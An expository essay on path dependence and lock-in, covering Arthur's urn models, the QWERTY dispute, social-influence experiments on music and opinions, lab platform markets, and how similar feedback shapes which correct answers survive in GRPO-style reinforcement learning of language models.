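Returns can also keep growing without limit and still not produce a monopoly. Suppose every doubling of a technology's adopters adds the same amount to its payoff. Buyers then respond to the ratio of adopters, and the lead needed to make them switch grows with the market. If S-agents switch to A only when A has twice as many adopters as B, and R-agents switch to B only when B has twice as many as A, a market that starts with three adopters of each locks in a little under half the time. One that starts with ten of each locks in less than 2 per cent of the time. In all other runs, each technology's share settles at one half.

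Bassanini and Dosi, in *Competing Technologies, Technological Monopolies and the Rate of Convergence*, concluded that, in general, monopoly depends on how strong increasing returns are relative to the differences between buyers, so unlimited increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

They also asked why stable sharing of a market seems rare in practice when so many conditions allow it. Bassanini and Dosi (1998) proved that a market can approach monopoly faster than it approaches any lasting split. They argue that conditions usually change before a split has time to settle. In Arthur's market, for example, if B has ten adopters when A locks in, B's share falls to 1 per cent by the 1,000th adoption. Under constant returns, by contrast, A's share is typically within one percentage point of one half only after 2,500 adoptions.

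For the same reason, the early part of a run may matter more than its limit. Dosi, Moneta and Stepanova (2019), in *Dynamic increasing returns and innovation diffusion*, used urn models to study how technologies spread over limited periods. They fitted the models to the adoption of motor ships in several European countries, where an S-shaped growth curve is more informative than the final share. A good fit supports the idea of feedback, but it doesn't show that another run would have ended differently.

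### Buyers who look ahead

Arthur's buyers consider only the payoff at the moment of choice. This is reasonable if the benefit comes from learning, because someone who buys an early machine does not get the improvements in later ones. It is less reasonable for a standard, whose value to a buyer also depends on who adopts it later.

Liebowitz and Margolis made this a central part of their criticism in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. In their reading of the example in which B improves faster, every adopter's payoff depends on the final number of adopters. They argued that if everyone knows the table and expects more than 30 adopters, everyone can see that B will be better. Everyone choosing B is then a Nash equilibrium, since nobody would gain by choosing A alone.

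But it is also an equilibrium for all of them to choose A. Someone who expects 90 others to choose A would get about 19 by joining them and only 4 by choosing B alone. Buyers cannot work out from the payoffs alone what the others will do. In *History vs. Expectations*, Krugman (1989) examined how one equilibrium comes to be selected. The starting conditions may determine which one occurs, or people may bring one about because they all expect it.

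Arthur thought that expectations would usually strengthen the tendency towards a single winner, even if people had very little basis for them. In the 1989 article, he concluded that rational expectations about later buyers can make lock-in worse. Buyers who care about future users have a reason to join the probable winner sooner, which brings the barriers closer together. If foresight halved the distance to each barrier in the example, lock-in would take 6 adoptions on average instead of 24.

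Expectations can also work against the leader. In *Competing technologies and market dominance*, Fontana (2008) studied rival standards for local computer networks and considered a case in which persistently unfavourable expectations cancelled an early technology's head start. Forecasting such a market requires knowing what buyers believe as well as how many have adopted each technology.

Liebowitz and Margolis also asked why anyone would buy first. If later buyers always get more value, everyone should wait. Arthur had ruled this out by assuming that buyers can't do without working equipment. That assumption is more plausible for a factory whose engine has just failed than for a family considering its first video recorder.

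More broadly, Liebowitz and Margolis count lock-in as a market failure only when someone could have recognised and achieved a better outcome at the time, which they call third-degree path dependence. On this view, if nobody could have known that B would improve faster, choosing A was unfortunate but not an avoidable error. Puffert replies that advocates of path dependence were mostly describing such cases. He cites Kenneth Arrow's remark that Arthur's approach applies where people's expectations rest on limited information, and David's argument that lock-in can happen before anyone knows the payoffs.

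The criticism is a strong argument against the claim that markets often pass over a better technology that people already know about, but a much weaker argument that the winner is predictable. In the market with R-agents and S-agents, neither technology is better for everyone, and the observer knows every payoff but still can't tell which will win.

### Owners who pay for early adopters

Nobody in Arthur's model owns A or B, so nobody profits from promoting them. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that an owner of the better technology would have a strong reason to subsidise early buyers and recover the money from later ones.

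This can work well, as in the example in which B improves faster. Suppose payoffs rise in steps of ten adopters, as in the table, and A's owner does nothing. B's owner has to pay the first ten buyers 6 each and the next ten 3 each, or 90 in total. After that, B needs no subsidy to be as good as A. If 80 more buyers follow, B's owner could charge them up to 840 in total before they would prefer A.

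If each technology has an owner, the owners can bid against each other for early buyers. Liebowitz and Margolis estimate that with 100 buyers, A's owner could afford to spend up to 1,450 and B's owner up to 2,090. The payoffs in Arthur's table add up to the same figure for A but only 1,750 for B. Either way, the owner of B, the better technology, can outbid the owner of A.

This requires an owner who knows early enough that B will improve faster, has the money to wait, and can charge later buyers. It also becomes more expensive with delay. Once 90 people have adopted A, its payoff is 19, and B's owner must spend 450 instead of 90 to make B equally attractive. Arthur assumed that anyone is free to copy the technology, in which case nobody can recover such an investment. Puffert adds that when rival owners both plan ahead, neither has full information or full control over events, so the outcome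 may still depend on history.

Owners may also change prices once they are ahead. Dosi, Ermoliev and Kaniovski studied firms that cut their prices until they reach a certain market share and raise them after that. Buyers generally choose the cheaper product, but choose partly at random when prices are close. If each firm starts raising its price only after it has more than half the market, the shares typically settle at one of two unequal splits, where the leader's higher price keeps the other firm in business.

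Which split occurs depends on how closely buyers follow prices. If chance affects buyers' choices only when prices are nearly equal, a firm that starts far enough ahead is certain to stay ahead, and chance decides the leader only when the firms start closer together. If chance plays a larger part, either firm can end up ahead from any starting position. Pricing can therefore prevent a monopoly without making it easier to predict which firm will lead.

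### Why small subsidies fail and large ones overshoot

A government might want to keep both technologies in use, as with road and rail. Arthur warned that subsidising the one that has fallen behind puts policy on a "razor-edge", because a small subsidy does not revive it and a large one drives out the leader.

In the example with barriers at 6 and 4, suppose A has locked in and is now 20 ahead. S-agents then prefer A by 16 units and R-agents prefer it by 26. The table shows what happens if the government offers every later buyer of B a fixed subsidy.

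| Subsidy for choosing B | A's chance of keeping the market |
|---|---|
| 16 or less | 100% |
| 17 | 90% |
| 20 | 60% |
| 23 | 30% |
| 26 or more | 0% |

A subsidy between 16 and 26 units reopens the competition, because S-agents choose B again while R-agents still choose A. With a subsidy of 20 units, A's lead again moves up and down at random until it reaches a new barrier, after 24 adoptions on average. The government would have to keep adjusting the subsidy to prevent either technology from winning.

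Arthur considered other policies and found problems with each. One would give early users of a new technology a right to compensation from later users. If the right covered only one narrow variant, latecomers could easily avoid paying, and if it covered a whole technology, such as steam propulsion, it would discourage others from exploring it. A government could instead pay people to try promising but unpopular technologies, but trying many of them is expensive and the returns are hard to judge.

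Arthur advised governments that clearly favour one technology to tilt the market towards it at the outset. In the example, a government that wanted B could pay the first buyer 6 units, the second 5, and so on down to 1. This would cost 21 units and give B the six-adopter lead it needs. Once A is 20 ahead, the first payment would have to be 26 units and the total would be 351. Choosing the better technology may therefore have become expensive by the time experience has shown which one it is.

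## What histories and repeated experiments show about lock-in

Anyone can run Arthur's model many times and count how often each technology wins, but a real market runs only once. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, illustrate the difficulty with the first Harry Potter book, which eight publishers rejected before it sold millions of copies. The rejections could be evidence that the book was lucky, or that the publishers misjudged what readers wanted. Sales records can't show which is right, because they cover only the history in which the book succeeded. Salganik and Watts imagine replaying events several times from the day of publication. If the book became a hit every time, its qualities would explain its success, but if it became a hit only sometimes, chance must have played a part.

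### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known dispute about lock-in concerns the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys on his machine to stop the typebars from jamming. Remington took over manufacture in 1873 and made the final changes to the layout. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals soon appeared. Some had no typebars and came with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row had ten letters that could spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

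David's explanation starts with touch typing, which began in the late 1880s on Remington's keyboard. Employers wanted machines that typists could already use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers had. Retraining typists was expensive, while changing the keys on a machine was becoming cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David compared the process to a generalised Pólya urn in which one layout is certain to win but nobody can predict which. He concluded that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". As evidence he cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented in 1932. According to the Navy, typists who switched to it repaid the cost of their retraining within ten days of full-time work.

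David therefore claimed both that another layout could have won and that the winner was worse. The critics mostly attacked the second claim. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout, and judged it about as good as any alternative. According to a summary of the case against Dvorak on Yarchive, the Navy's study took place under Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, the Navy's own time-and-motion expert. In the 1950s, the US government commissioned Earle Strong to check the results. His study, which had proper controls according to the web page *The Dvorak Keyboard*, found little advantage in switching and ended serious efforts to replace QWERTY.

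By the 1990s, other writers were using the keyboard to support much broader claims than David's. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) cites a *Harvard Law Review* article that used the keyboard to support the idea that pure luck decides who wins and loses. David had written that his story was only an illustration and did not show how much of the world works this way.

In 1995, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence. In the first, early events decide the outcome, but it is no worse than the alternatives. In the second, the outcome turns out to be worse, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third, the error was avoidable. If QWERTY is as good as Dvorak's layout, its success is at most a first-degree case. Even if Dvorak's layout is better, nobody could have chosen it in the 1890s. To show that QWERTY is a third-degree case, one would need evidence that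 the Ideal keyboard was clearly better than QWERTY, or that switching to Dvorak's layout after 1932 would have repaid its full cost.

The critics' evidence about typing speed barely weakens David's first claim. QWERTY could have won by chance even if it is just as good as its rivals, as one side of the road did on Arthur's island.

Later writers have disagreed about both claims. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability theory and electronic word searches to test stories about QWERTY's origins, and found strong support for David's arguments. But Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, write that David's article left many people with two misconceptions. The Digitopoly post *Vox gets QWERTY wrong* (2017) argues that the effort of learning a new layout once is not what keeps QWERTY in place. It gives the example of a man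 who decided against switching to Dvorak's layout because he would have had to install drivers on every Windows computer he used.

### What parallel runs can measure

Researchers can't rerun the 1890s, but they can randomly assign people to separate groups, give every group the same options, and let each develop independently. They can then measure how much each option's share still changes within a group over time, and how much the shares differ between groups at the same stage. If the changes within each group shrink toward zero, the groups are settling, and if the differences between groups also shrink toward zero, they are all settling on the same shares.

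The table shows why both measurements are needed. It compares a fair coin with a Pólya urn that starts with one ball of each colour. Sizes are typical (root-mean-square) values in percentage points.

| | Fair coin | Pólya urn |
|---|---|---|
| Change within a run, 100th to 200th draw | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Change within a run, 10,000th to 20,000th draw | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Difference between two runs after 100 draws | 7.1 | 40.4 |
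| Difference between two runs after 10,000 draws | 0.7 | 40.8 |

In a single run, the coin and the urn look about equally settled at each stage. Only a comparison with other runs shows that the urn could have settled at a different proportion.

Groups of people differ a little even when nobody influences anybody, just as two series of 100 coin tosses do. The experiments therefore need a control group whose members choose without seeing what others have chosen. This group shows how large the accidental differences are and which option people prefer when they decide alone. Without knowing that preference, nobody could tell whether a worse option had won. Random assignment also deals with Heckman's problem, because the groups start with no systematic hidden differences.

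*Learning by the experience of others* (Narduzzo and Warglien, 1995) reports a laboratory experiment on an urn-like market, in which people chose products based on earlier choosers' experience. Early differences in market share grew, and the shares depended heavily on the first few choices. Arbitrary, unequal shares tended to last. The experiment supports the claims that such markets settle and that early events affect the shares they settle on. But participants used different rules for choosing, so some choices strengthened the leader and others weakened it, and the final shares also depended on when each kind of choice was made.

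### Hit songs in parallel worlds

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) reports two much larger experiments by Salganik, Dodds and Watts. They invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Each experiment had eight "worlds" of about 700 people, who could see how often others in their world had downloaded each song. A control group of about 1,400 saw no download counts. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, the most downloaded songs came first for everyone outside the control group.

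To measure unpredictability, Salganik and colleagues calculated how much each song's share of downloads differed, on average, between two worlds. They then split the control group into random halves 1,000 times and made the same comparison. In both experiments, the worlds differed significantly more than the halves. Listing the songs by popularity increased the differences between worlds by about 50 per cent, but this increase narrowly missed statistical significance.

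Quality, as measured by the control group's downloads, still mattered. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and Watts report that the songs' average ranks across the eight worlds were almost the same in both experiments, with a correlation of 0.93. An observer could therefore forecast a song's average rank well, but its success in a particular world much less well.

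Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with 2,930 people who were mostly older and had different tastes. Success was again less predictable when people could see the download counts, but the worlds differed less than before. The new participants listened to about twice as many songs each, and Salganik and Watts suggest this made it harder for good songs to go unnoticed.

These experiments clearly show that similar groups can reach different results, but it is less certain that the groups had settled. The average difference between worlds levelled off as more people took part, and Salganik and colleagues took this as a sign that more participants would not have changed much. But the download counts are cumulative, so they respond slowly when people's behaviour changes.

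In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) split each world's downloads into earlier and later halves and compared the ranking of songs in each half with the control group's ranking. In the first experiment, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, almost the 0.79 he would expect if people had ignored popularity. In the second, the average rose from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with an expected 0.75, although the correlation fell in one of the eight worlds. Most worlds were therefore still moving toward the control group's ranking. He suggests that early listeners had too many songs to try and missed many of the best, while later listeners mostly tried popular songs, which were increasingly the good ones.

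The two findings are compatible, because two worlds can rank the songs identically while the top song gets 5 per cent of downloads in one and 15 per cent in the other. Van de Rijt accepts that influence makes the size of a success unpredictable, but expects the ranking to follow quality in the long run.

### What happens to a false lead

A stricter test of whether a worse option can win is to give it a large lead and see whether the lead lasts. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, did this in a music market with 12,207 participants by reversing the songs' apparent popularity, so that the most downloaded song looked like the least downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became partly real. But van de Rijt reanalysed the data and found that the false lead of every worse song shrank. Among the later participants, the best song was again ahead of the worst in both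 worlds, though in one world by only 75 downloads to 74.

In his own experiment, van de Rijt asked 5,068 people to choose between the options in seven pairs, which included artworks, pieces of music and film stars running for president. In the control group, between 31 and 41 per cent chose the less popular option. About 3,500 other participants saw counts that began with a false lead of about 93 per cent for that option. The first 100 of them chose it about half the time, and later participants chose it less often. In all seven pairs, the option that the control group preferred eventually had the majority.

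The false lead shrank because the worse option's share of new choices was smaller than its share of all choices so far. Van de Rijt found the same pattern in several older experiments, three of which appear in the table.

| Experiment | Earlier choices for the worse option | Next people who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging which lines are equally long, all others wrong | 100% | 37% |
| The same, with one other person right | 87.5% | 9% |
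| Guessing which urn a ball came from | 90% | 77% |
| The same, with a smaller majority | 64% | 57% |
| Comparing two wines, one with vinegar in it | 88% | 17% |

In Solomon Asch's line experiments in the 1950s, group influence led people to give obviously wrong answers over a third of the time. The experiments are often used to show how strong such influence can be, but in every row of the table, it was too weak to sustain the worse option's lead.

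Van de Rijt did find lock-in when he restricted what people could choose. Each participant saw only the options that two randomly selected earlier participants had picked. If both had picked the same option, the computer selected it automatically. Let *x* be the worse option's share and *p* the probability that someone who sees both options picks the worse one. The worse option then gets the next choice with probability *x*² + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*p*. If *p* is one half, this equals *x*, as in Pólya's urn. If *p* is 42 per cent, a worse option with a 93 per cent share still gets about 92 per cent of the next choices, so its lead shrinks very slowly. In two of the seven cases, more than half of the people who saw both options picked the worse one, and its lead became permanent.

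### Which party holds which opinion

Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, studied political opinions, which are closer to values than musical tastes are. In their first experiment, 2,271 American Democrats and Republicans said whether they agreed with 20 statements on unfamiliar issues, such as banning cryptocurrencies. The researchers randomly assigned them to ten worlds. In eight, participants saw which party's members had so far been more likely to agree with each statement in their own world. In the other two, they saw nothing about earlier answers.

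Without this information, the parties did not differ significantly on any statement. With it, the average gap between strong supporters of the two parties rose from about 10 to 29 percentage points. But on 13 of the 20 statements, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. Between any two worlds, the parties swapped sides on 49 per cent of statements on average, about what coin tosses would produce.

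The first ten people to answer had a large effect. The gap between the parties among them predicted the gap among everybody who followed, with a correlation of 0.67. The gap in the two worlds without influence was a weaker guide. (Macy and colleagues give that correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.)

Unrelated opinions also became linked, but the links differed between worlds. In one world, most Republicans agreed and most Democrats disagreed with statements about great books, obedience and gas engines, while the opposite was true of statements about robot lawyers, licensed jurors and group loyalty. On average, the correlations between pairs of opinions in one world explained only 3 per cent of the variation in the same correlations in another. Someone who knew only one world might still look for a philosophy that explained its combination of opinions.

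When Macy and colleagues compared the first, middle and last third of participants, they found no sign that the worlds were becoming more alike. They attribute the difference from the music experiments to what participants could see. In those experiments, each download of an unpopular song slightly raised its count, which encouraged the next person to try it. Participants in the opinion experiment saw only which party was more likely to agree, so a few unusual answers did not weaken the signal unless they changed which party that was.

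The outcome became more predictable when people thought more about the statements. In a second experiment, 2,310 people first chose an explanation for their party's position and then predicted which party would be more likely to agree, for a chance to win $100. In 38 per cent of cases, people who could see the earlier answers predicted the opposite of what those answers suggested. The worlds where people could not see earlier answers now predicted the final gap better (a correlation of 0.69) than the first ten people did (0.42).

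Macy and colleagues chose issues on which few people had firm views. They do not dispute that religious and ideological commitments shape opinions on subjects such as reproductive rights. Their results therefore apply mainly to how parties take sides on new issues.

### Why some worse options keep their lead

Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024), in *The marginal majority effect*, use the theorem of Hill and colleagues to explain why van de Rijt and Macy got different results. The less appealing of two options can keep a majority only if, at some share above one half, it attracts more than that share of new choices.

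People often respond to which option is ahead, almost regardless of how far ahead it is. If the options are A and B, A's chance of being chosen then jumps when it takes the lead. Let *M* be the size of this jump, and let *d* be B's chance of being chosen minus A's when they are equally popular. When A is just ahead, its chance is ½ − *d*/2 + *M*/2. If *M* is larger than *d*, this is more than one half, so A can keep its majority.

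Suppose that 40 per cent of people choose A when the two options are level, so *d* is 0.2. If *M* is 0.3 and the size of the lead makes no difference, 55 per cent choose A when it is ahead and 25 per cent when it is behind. Its share therefore settles at either 55 or 25 per cent. In this case, the worse option can keep a small lead without becoming a monopoly.

If people see only which option leads, an early lead also becomes hard to reverse. Suppose the options are equally appealing and 60 per cent of people choose whichever is ahead. An option that trails by two after ten choices has a 44 per cent chance of ever drawing level, but one that trails by 20 after 100 choices has a chance of about 1 in 3,300.

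Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested their condition on van de Rijt's seven questions, Macy's 20 statements and 30 trivia questions from a 2021 experiment by Frey and van de Rijt. The less appealing option (for Macy's statements, the party inherently less likely to agree) finished with a majority in at least one group in 27 of the 28 cases where *M* was larger than *d*, and in 5 of the other 29. In van de Rijt's experiment, the jump was large only for pairs in which one option was much more appealing, so the better option always recovered. In Macy's experiment, participants saw only which party was ahead, so any influence had to take the form of a jump.

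The test for lock-in is easy to meet, because it requires only one group to end with the wrong majority. The longer trivia trials had only 100 people per group, and Gelastopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some of the wrong majorities might have disappeared if the trials had continued.

### Laboratory markets

A keyboard layout becomes more useful as it spreads, because a typist who learns the most common layout can work for more employers. Songs and opinions do not gain value in quite this way. A song, for example, sounds the same however many people download it. Van de Rijt expressly limits his conclusions to cases in which popularity does not change what an option is worth, so his results do not refute David's account or Arthur's model.

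Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested the keyboard problem more directly by having people repeatedly choose between two platforms, one of which was inferior but sometimes had a head start. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes their finding that participants never got stuck on the inferior platform in 60 runs. This is good evidence against frequent lock-in under those conditions, but weaker evidence against occasional lock-in. If lock-in happened in 5 per cent of runs, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none in 60 independent runs.

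Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011), in *Competing Matchmakers*, found that when platforms differed mainly in quality, markets always moved to the more efficient one, even when theory allowed both to survive. According to Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)*, participants played in groups of four or eight and converged on one platform even when the two were identical. This supports the claim that such markets settle. When the platforms were identical, an observer could not have predicted from the platforms themselves which one a group would choose.

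Whether players recovered from an inferior platform depended on details of the game. In *Ongoing quest for QWERTY*, Heggedal (2012) reproduced Hossain and Morgan's result, but it disappeared when he slightly raised some of the payoffs for failing to coordinate, without changing which outcome was best for everyone. *Platform selection in the lab* reports the same finding, and also that players do worse when the inferior platform starts with a monopoly.

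Group size also matters. In a group of four, one player who switches moves a quarter of the market, and the others can easily follow. A typist who switched in 1895 would have had almost no effect on the choices of employers and other typists.

### How long a run has to be

QWERTY has led for more than a century, but that is only one run. The experiments provide many runs, but even van de Rijt's had only about 3,500 people choosing between each pair. Over so few choices, a slowly shrinking lead can easily look permanent. In the urn where 10 per cent of choices ignore history, for example, a lead after ten choices shrinks, on average, by only about a fifth by the 100th choice, and by less than half by the 3,500th.

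Researchers can sometimes forecast how a run will end by checking whether an option's chance of being chosen is above or below its present share. This works well when the difference is large, as in van de Rijt's experiment, but small differences take a lot of data to detect. If an option has 60 per cent of past choices and is getting 58 per cent of new ones, telling the two figures apart with 95 per cent confidence takes about 2,300 new choices, all made while the option's share stays close to 60 per cent.

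The experiments also leave out much of what can strengthen or end lock-in outside the laboratory. Participants in the music and opinion experiments had not spent months learning a skill or bought equipment that worked with only one option, so they could easily switch from the leading option to another. The options also stayed the same throughout each experiment. *Innovation and Lock-in* (Cantner and Vannuccini, 2016) presents a model in which continuing improvements to the alternatives can, under some conditions, reverse a market's movement towards a single winner.

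The leading option can also become better or worse after it has won. Digitopoly suggests that QWERTY may now be close to the best layout for phones, where the keys are too small for accurate typing and software guesses which key the user meant to press.

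## Feedback in AI training that works like an urn

Developers often train language models on text the models wrote themselves. A model's output in one round then affects its output in the next, much as drawing a ball from an urn affects later draws. The table shows how three such loops correspond to an urn.

| Loop | Ball | Draw | Added ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding a model's own answers | A small amount of probability on one answer | The model samples an answer | If the answer earns a reward, an update makes it more probable |
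| Retraining on generated text | One place in the training text | The current model writes a word | The word takes a place in the next training text |
| People using a model that learns from them | One statement of an opinion in the training text | A user reads the opinion in the model's answer | The user repeats it in text that trains a later model |

Each new ball changes the proportions in Pólya's urn less as the urn grows, but the training updates in these loops need not shrink. If the learning rate, which sets their size, stays constant, the thousandth update can change the probabilities as much as the first. The loop then works more like the urn whose old balls lose weight, where even linear feedback leaves only one colour.

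### Rewarding a model's own answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers a question several times, a program checks each answer, and an update makes the correct ones more probable. A widely used method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It samples a group of answers to each question, gives each answer an advantage, and makes answers with positive advantages more probable. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If nine out of ten answers are correct and earn 1, and the wrong one earns 0, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.33 and the wrong one has −3.

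Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point out that this reward is the same for every correct answer. A model that always solves a problem with algebra gets the same reward as one that always uses geometry or one that uses each half the time. The reward therefore doesn't determine how the model divides its probability among correct methods, which depends instead on what the model happens to sample.

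The test used a toy setting with 20 possible outputs, three of which were correct. Each run trained with GRPO for 300 steps, and there were five seeds for each of three starting points.

| Starting proportions of the three correct answers | Dominant answer at the end |
|---|---|
| Equal | The first in three runs, the second in one, the third in one |
| 41%, 32%, 27% | The first in all five runs |
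| 57%, 29%, 14% | The first in all five runs |

When the answers started level, an observer could have predicted that one would come to dominate, but not which one. When one answer started nine percentage points ahead, it won all five runs. Five runs are too few to show that such a lead guarantees a win, because an answer with a two in three chance of winning each run would still win all five about one time in eight.

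Lochab and colleagues compare the process to a Pólya urn, but an ordinary Pólya urn would keep all three colours. Such a process can collapse onto one answer only if the feedback is stronger than linear or the updates do not shrink, and their toy model meets both conditions.

### Two ways to write the same update

In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) reached a different conclusion about GRPO. In their analysis, it leaves the proportions among correct answers unchanged on average, and they shift only through random variation in sampling, which is called neutral drift. They did find winner-takes-all feedback in STaR (the Self-Taught Reasoner, from 2022), which trains a model on its own solutions that reached the right answer.

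The two accounts of GRPO differ in their parameterisation of the policy, which is how they represent the model's probabilities. A language model gives each possible output a score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. In a toy model with one logit per answer, the logarithm of the ratio of two answers' probabilities, *p*₁/*p*₂, is the difference between their logits.

In the version that Lochab and colleagues analyse, a correct answer's logit rises by *c* × *A* each time the model samples it, where *c* is the learning rate and *A* the advantage. An answer with probability *p* comes up *Kp* times on average in a group of *K*. If we treat *A* as fixed, the average change in log(*p*₁/*p*₂) is therefore

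*c* × *A* × *K* × (*p*₁ − *p*₂).

This is positive if answer 1 is ahead, so its lead tends to grow.

The theoretical version that Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, *e*ᶜ, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. For two correct answers,

new *p*₁ / new *p*₂ = *e*ᶜ*p*₁ / *e*ᶜ*p*₂ = *p*₁/*p*₂.

The ratio, and so its logarithm, stays the same.

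Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and the model is wrong the rest of the time. A typical group of ten answers contains six of the first, three of the second and one wrong answer. With a learning rate of 0.1, the logits of the correct answers rise by 0.2 and 0.1, so the ratio of their probabilities grows from 2 to 2.21. Under the other update, the ratio stays at 2.

The difference arises because a rare answer seldom appears in a group, so its logit seldom rises. To give it the same average proportional gain as a common answer, the update would have to divide by the answer's probability, as the natural policy gradient method does. The reward is the same in both cases, so the reward alone doesn't determine whether a training process has linear or superlinear feedback.

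The same is true of STaR. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's analysis, log(*p*₁/*p*₂) grows in proportion to *p*₁ − *p*₂, as in the formula above for GRPO. But if each round of STaR refitted the model completely to the accepted solutions, the new proportions would be those in the sample. These equal the old proportions on average, so this version of STaR would drift neutrally.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar also ran a sampled version of GRPO that updates logits. On average, it too widens the gap between two correct answers, but in proportion to the model's error rate. When the model is rarely wrong, the gap widens so slowly that the change could easily look like neutral drift.

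The toy results in the table above fit the widening version better. Under neutral drift, an answer's chance of taking over equals its starting share, so an answer that starts with 41 per cent would win all five runs only about one time in 86.

Neutral drift can also end with a single answer, but it takes longer. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's simulations of GRPO, with eight correct solutions and four wrong ones, one solution typically became dominant after about 4,700 steps when each step used 16 samples. With 64 samples, no solution had become dominant after 5,000 steps. This fits the theory, which predicts that drift slows in proportion to the number of samples, so 64 samples would require roughly 19,000 steps.

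Developers normally run GRPO with ordinary gradient steps rather than natural ones, which is a reason to expect widening in practice. But neither formula describes a real language model exactly, because the model does not have a separate logit for each complete answer. It generates answers word by word using weights that all answers share, so an update that favours one proof also changes the probability of similar proofs.

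### When every answer is right

GRPO compares answers only within a group, so if all the answers are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group produces no update, as Lochab and colleagues note. Their experiments with language models used groups of eight answers. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time gets all eight right in 66 per cent of groups, and one that is right 99 per cent of the time does so in 92 per cent.

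The advantage *A* in the widening formula therefore shrinks as errors disappear, so the mix of correct answers can stop changing before one of them takes over. How far the leading answer pulls ahead depends on how much the error rate falls during training. The table follows the average logit update for a model with two correct answers and 17 equally likely wrong ones.

| Error rate | Leader's share of correct answers |
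|---|---|
| 10% (at the start) | 60% |
| 5% | 68% |
| 1% | 88% |
| 0.1% | 98% |

Each tenfold reduction in errors takes several times as many updates as the one before, so training may well stop partway. A model that was nearly always right when training began may keep almost the same mix it started with.

A frozen mix, like a settled Pólya urn, doesn't meet David's definition of lock-in. For example, training on other questions could change the mix through the shared weights. Freezing also doesn't make the mix easier to predict beforehand, because it preserves whatever lead arose by chance earlier in the run.

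Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's equation for drift leaves this effect out. Its random term depends on the batch size but not on the error rate, so under the equation a model that never made a mistake would keep drifting, whereas in GRPO itself that model would get no updates.

### Settling on a worse action

Under some training methods, chance can also decide between actions that are not equally good. Wesley Chung and colleagues proved in 2020 that natural policy gradient can settle on a worse action with positive probability, depending on the baseline it subtracts from the reward. In 2021, Jincheng Mei and colleagues proved a more general trade-off for simple repeated choices. A method that learns only from the actions it samples, with no other information about the rewards, can either be almost certain to find the best action or converge faster than 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of steps,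 but not both.

The argument resembles the calculation for the urn with squared feedback. Suppose two actions start equally likely, both earn a positive reward, and the method subtracts no baseline. Natural policy gradient then multiplies the odds of an action by at least some fixed factor each time the model takes it. If that factor is two, the probability that the model takes the worse action every time is at least

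1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 × 8/9 × …

This product converges to about 0.21, so in at least a fifth of runs the model would never try the better action.

If the two rewards were equal, this method would leave the ratio between the actions unchanged on average. So an update that is neutral on average can still commit a run to one action very early.

GRPO partly protects against settling on a wrong answer by subtracting the group's average reward. As long as a group contains at least one correct answer, the wrong ones become less probable. But if the correct answer has a probability of only 1 in 1,000, more than 99 per cent of groups of eight won't contain it, and the model learns nothing from those groups.

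### Rules that keep several answers

If a reward gives all correct answers the same score, developers can add a rule that favors the rarer ones. Lochab and colleagues modified GRPO so that rarer correct answers get larger updates, and proved that their new objective is optimized only when all correct answers are equally likely. They trained three language models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Compared with GRPO, the new method raised the average chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points. Success on a single attempt fell by two percentage points for the smallest model and barely changed for the others.

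This is evidence that GRPO had narrowed the range of solutions in real models more than it needed to, but not that chance decided which solutions survived, because the same ones could survive in every run.

A simpler remedy is to reward entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's equations, any positive reward for entropy makes the proportions among GRPO's correct answers converge to equality. But the effect can be very slow. One of their simulations used a learning rate of 0.15 and an entropy weight of 0.0003. At those settings, a gap between two log-probabilities takes about 15,000 steps to halve, and the runs lasted only 5,000. The theoretical limit is therefore a poor guide to what anyone would observe, as it is in the urn where 1 per cent of choices ignore history.

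A stronger entropy reward works faster but also makes wrong answers more likely, because it spreads probability over every possible output. Lochab and colleagues note that the problem is worst on easy questions. When every answer in a group is correct, GRPO's own signal disappears and the entropy reward alone determines the update.

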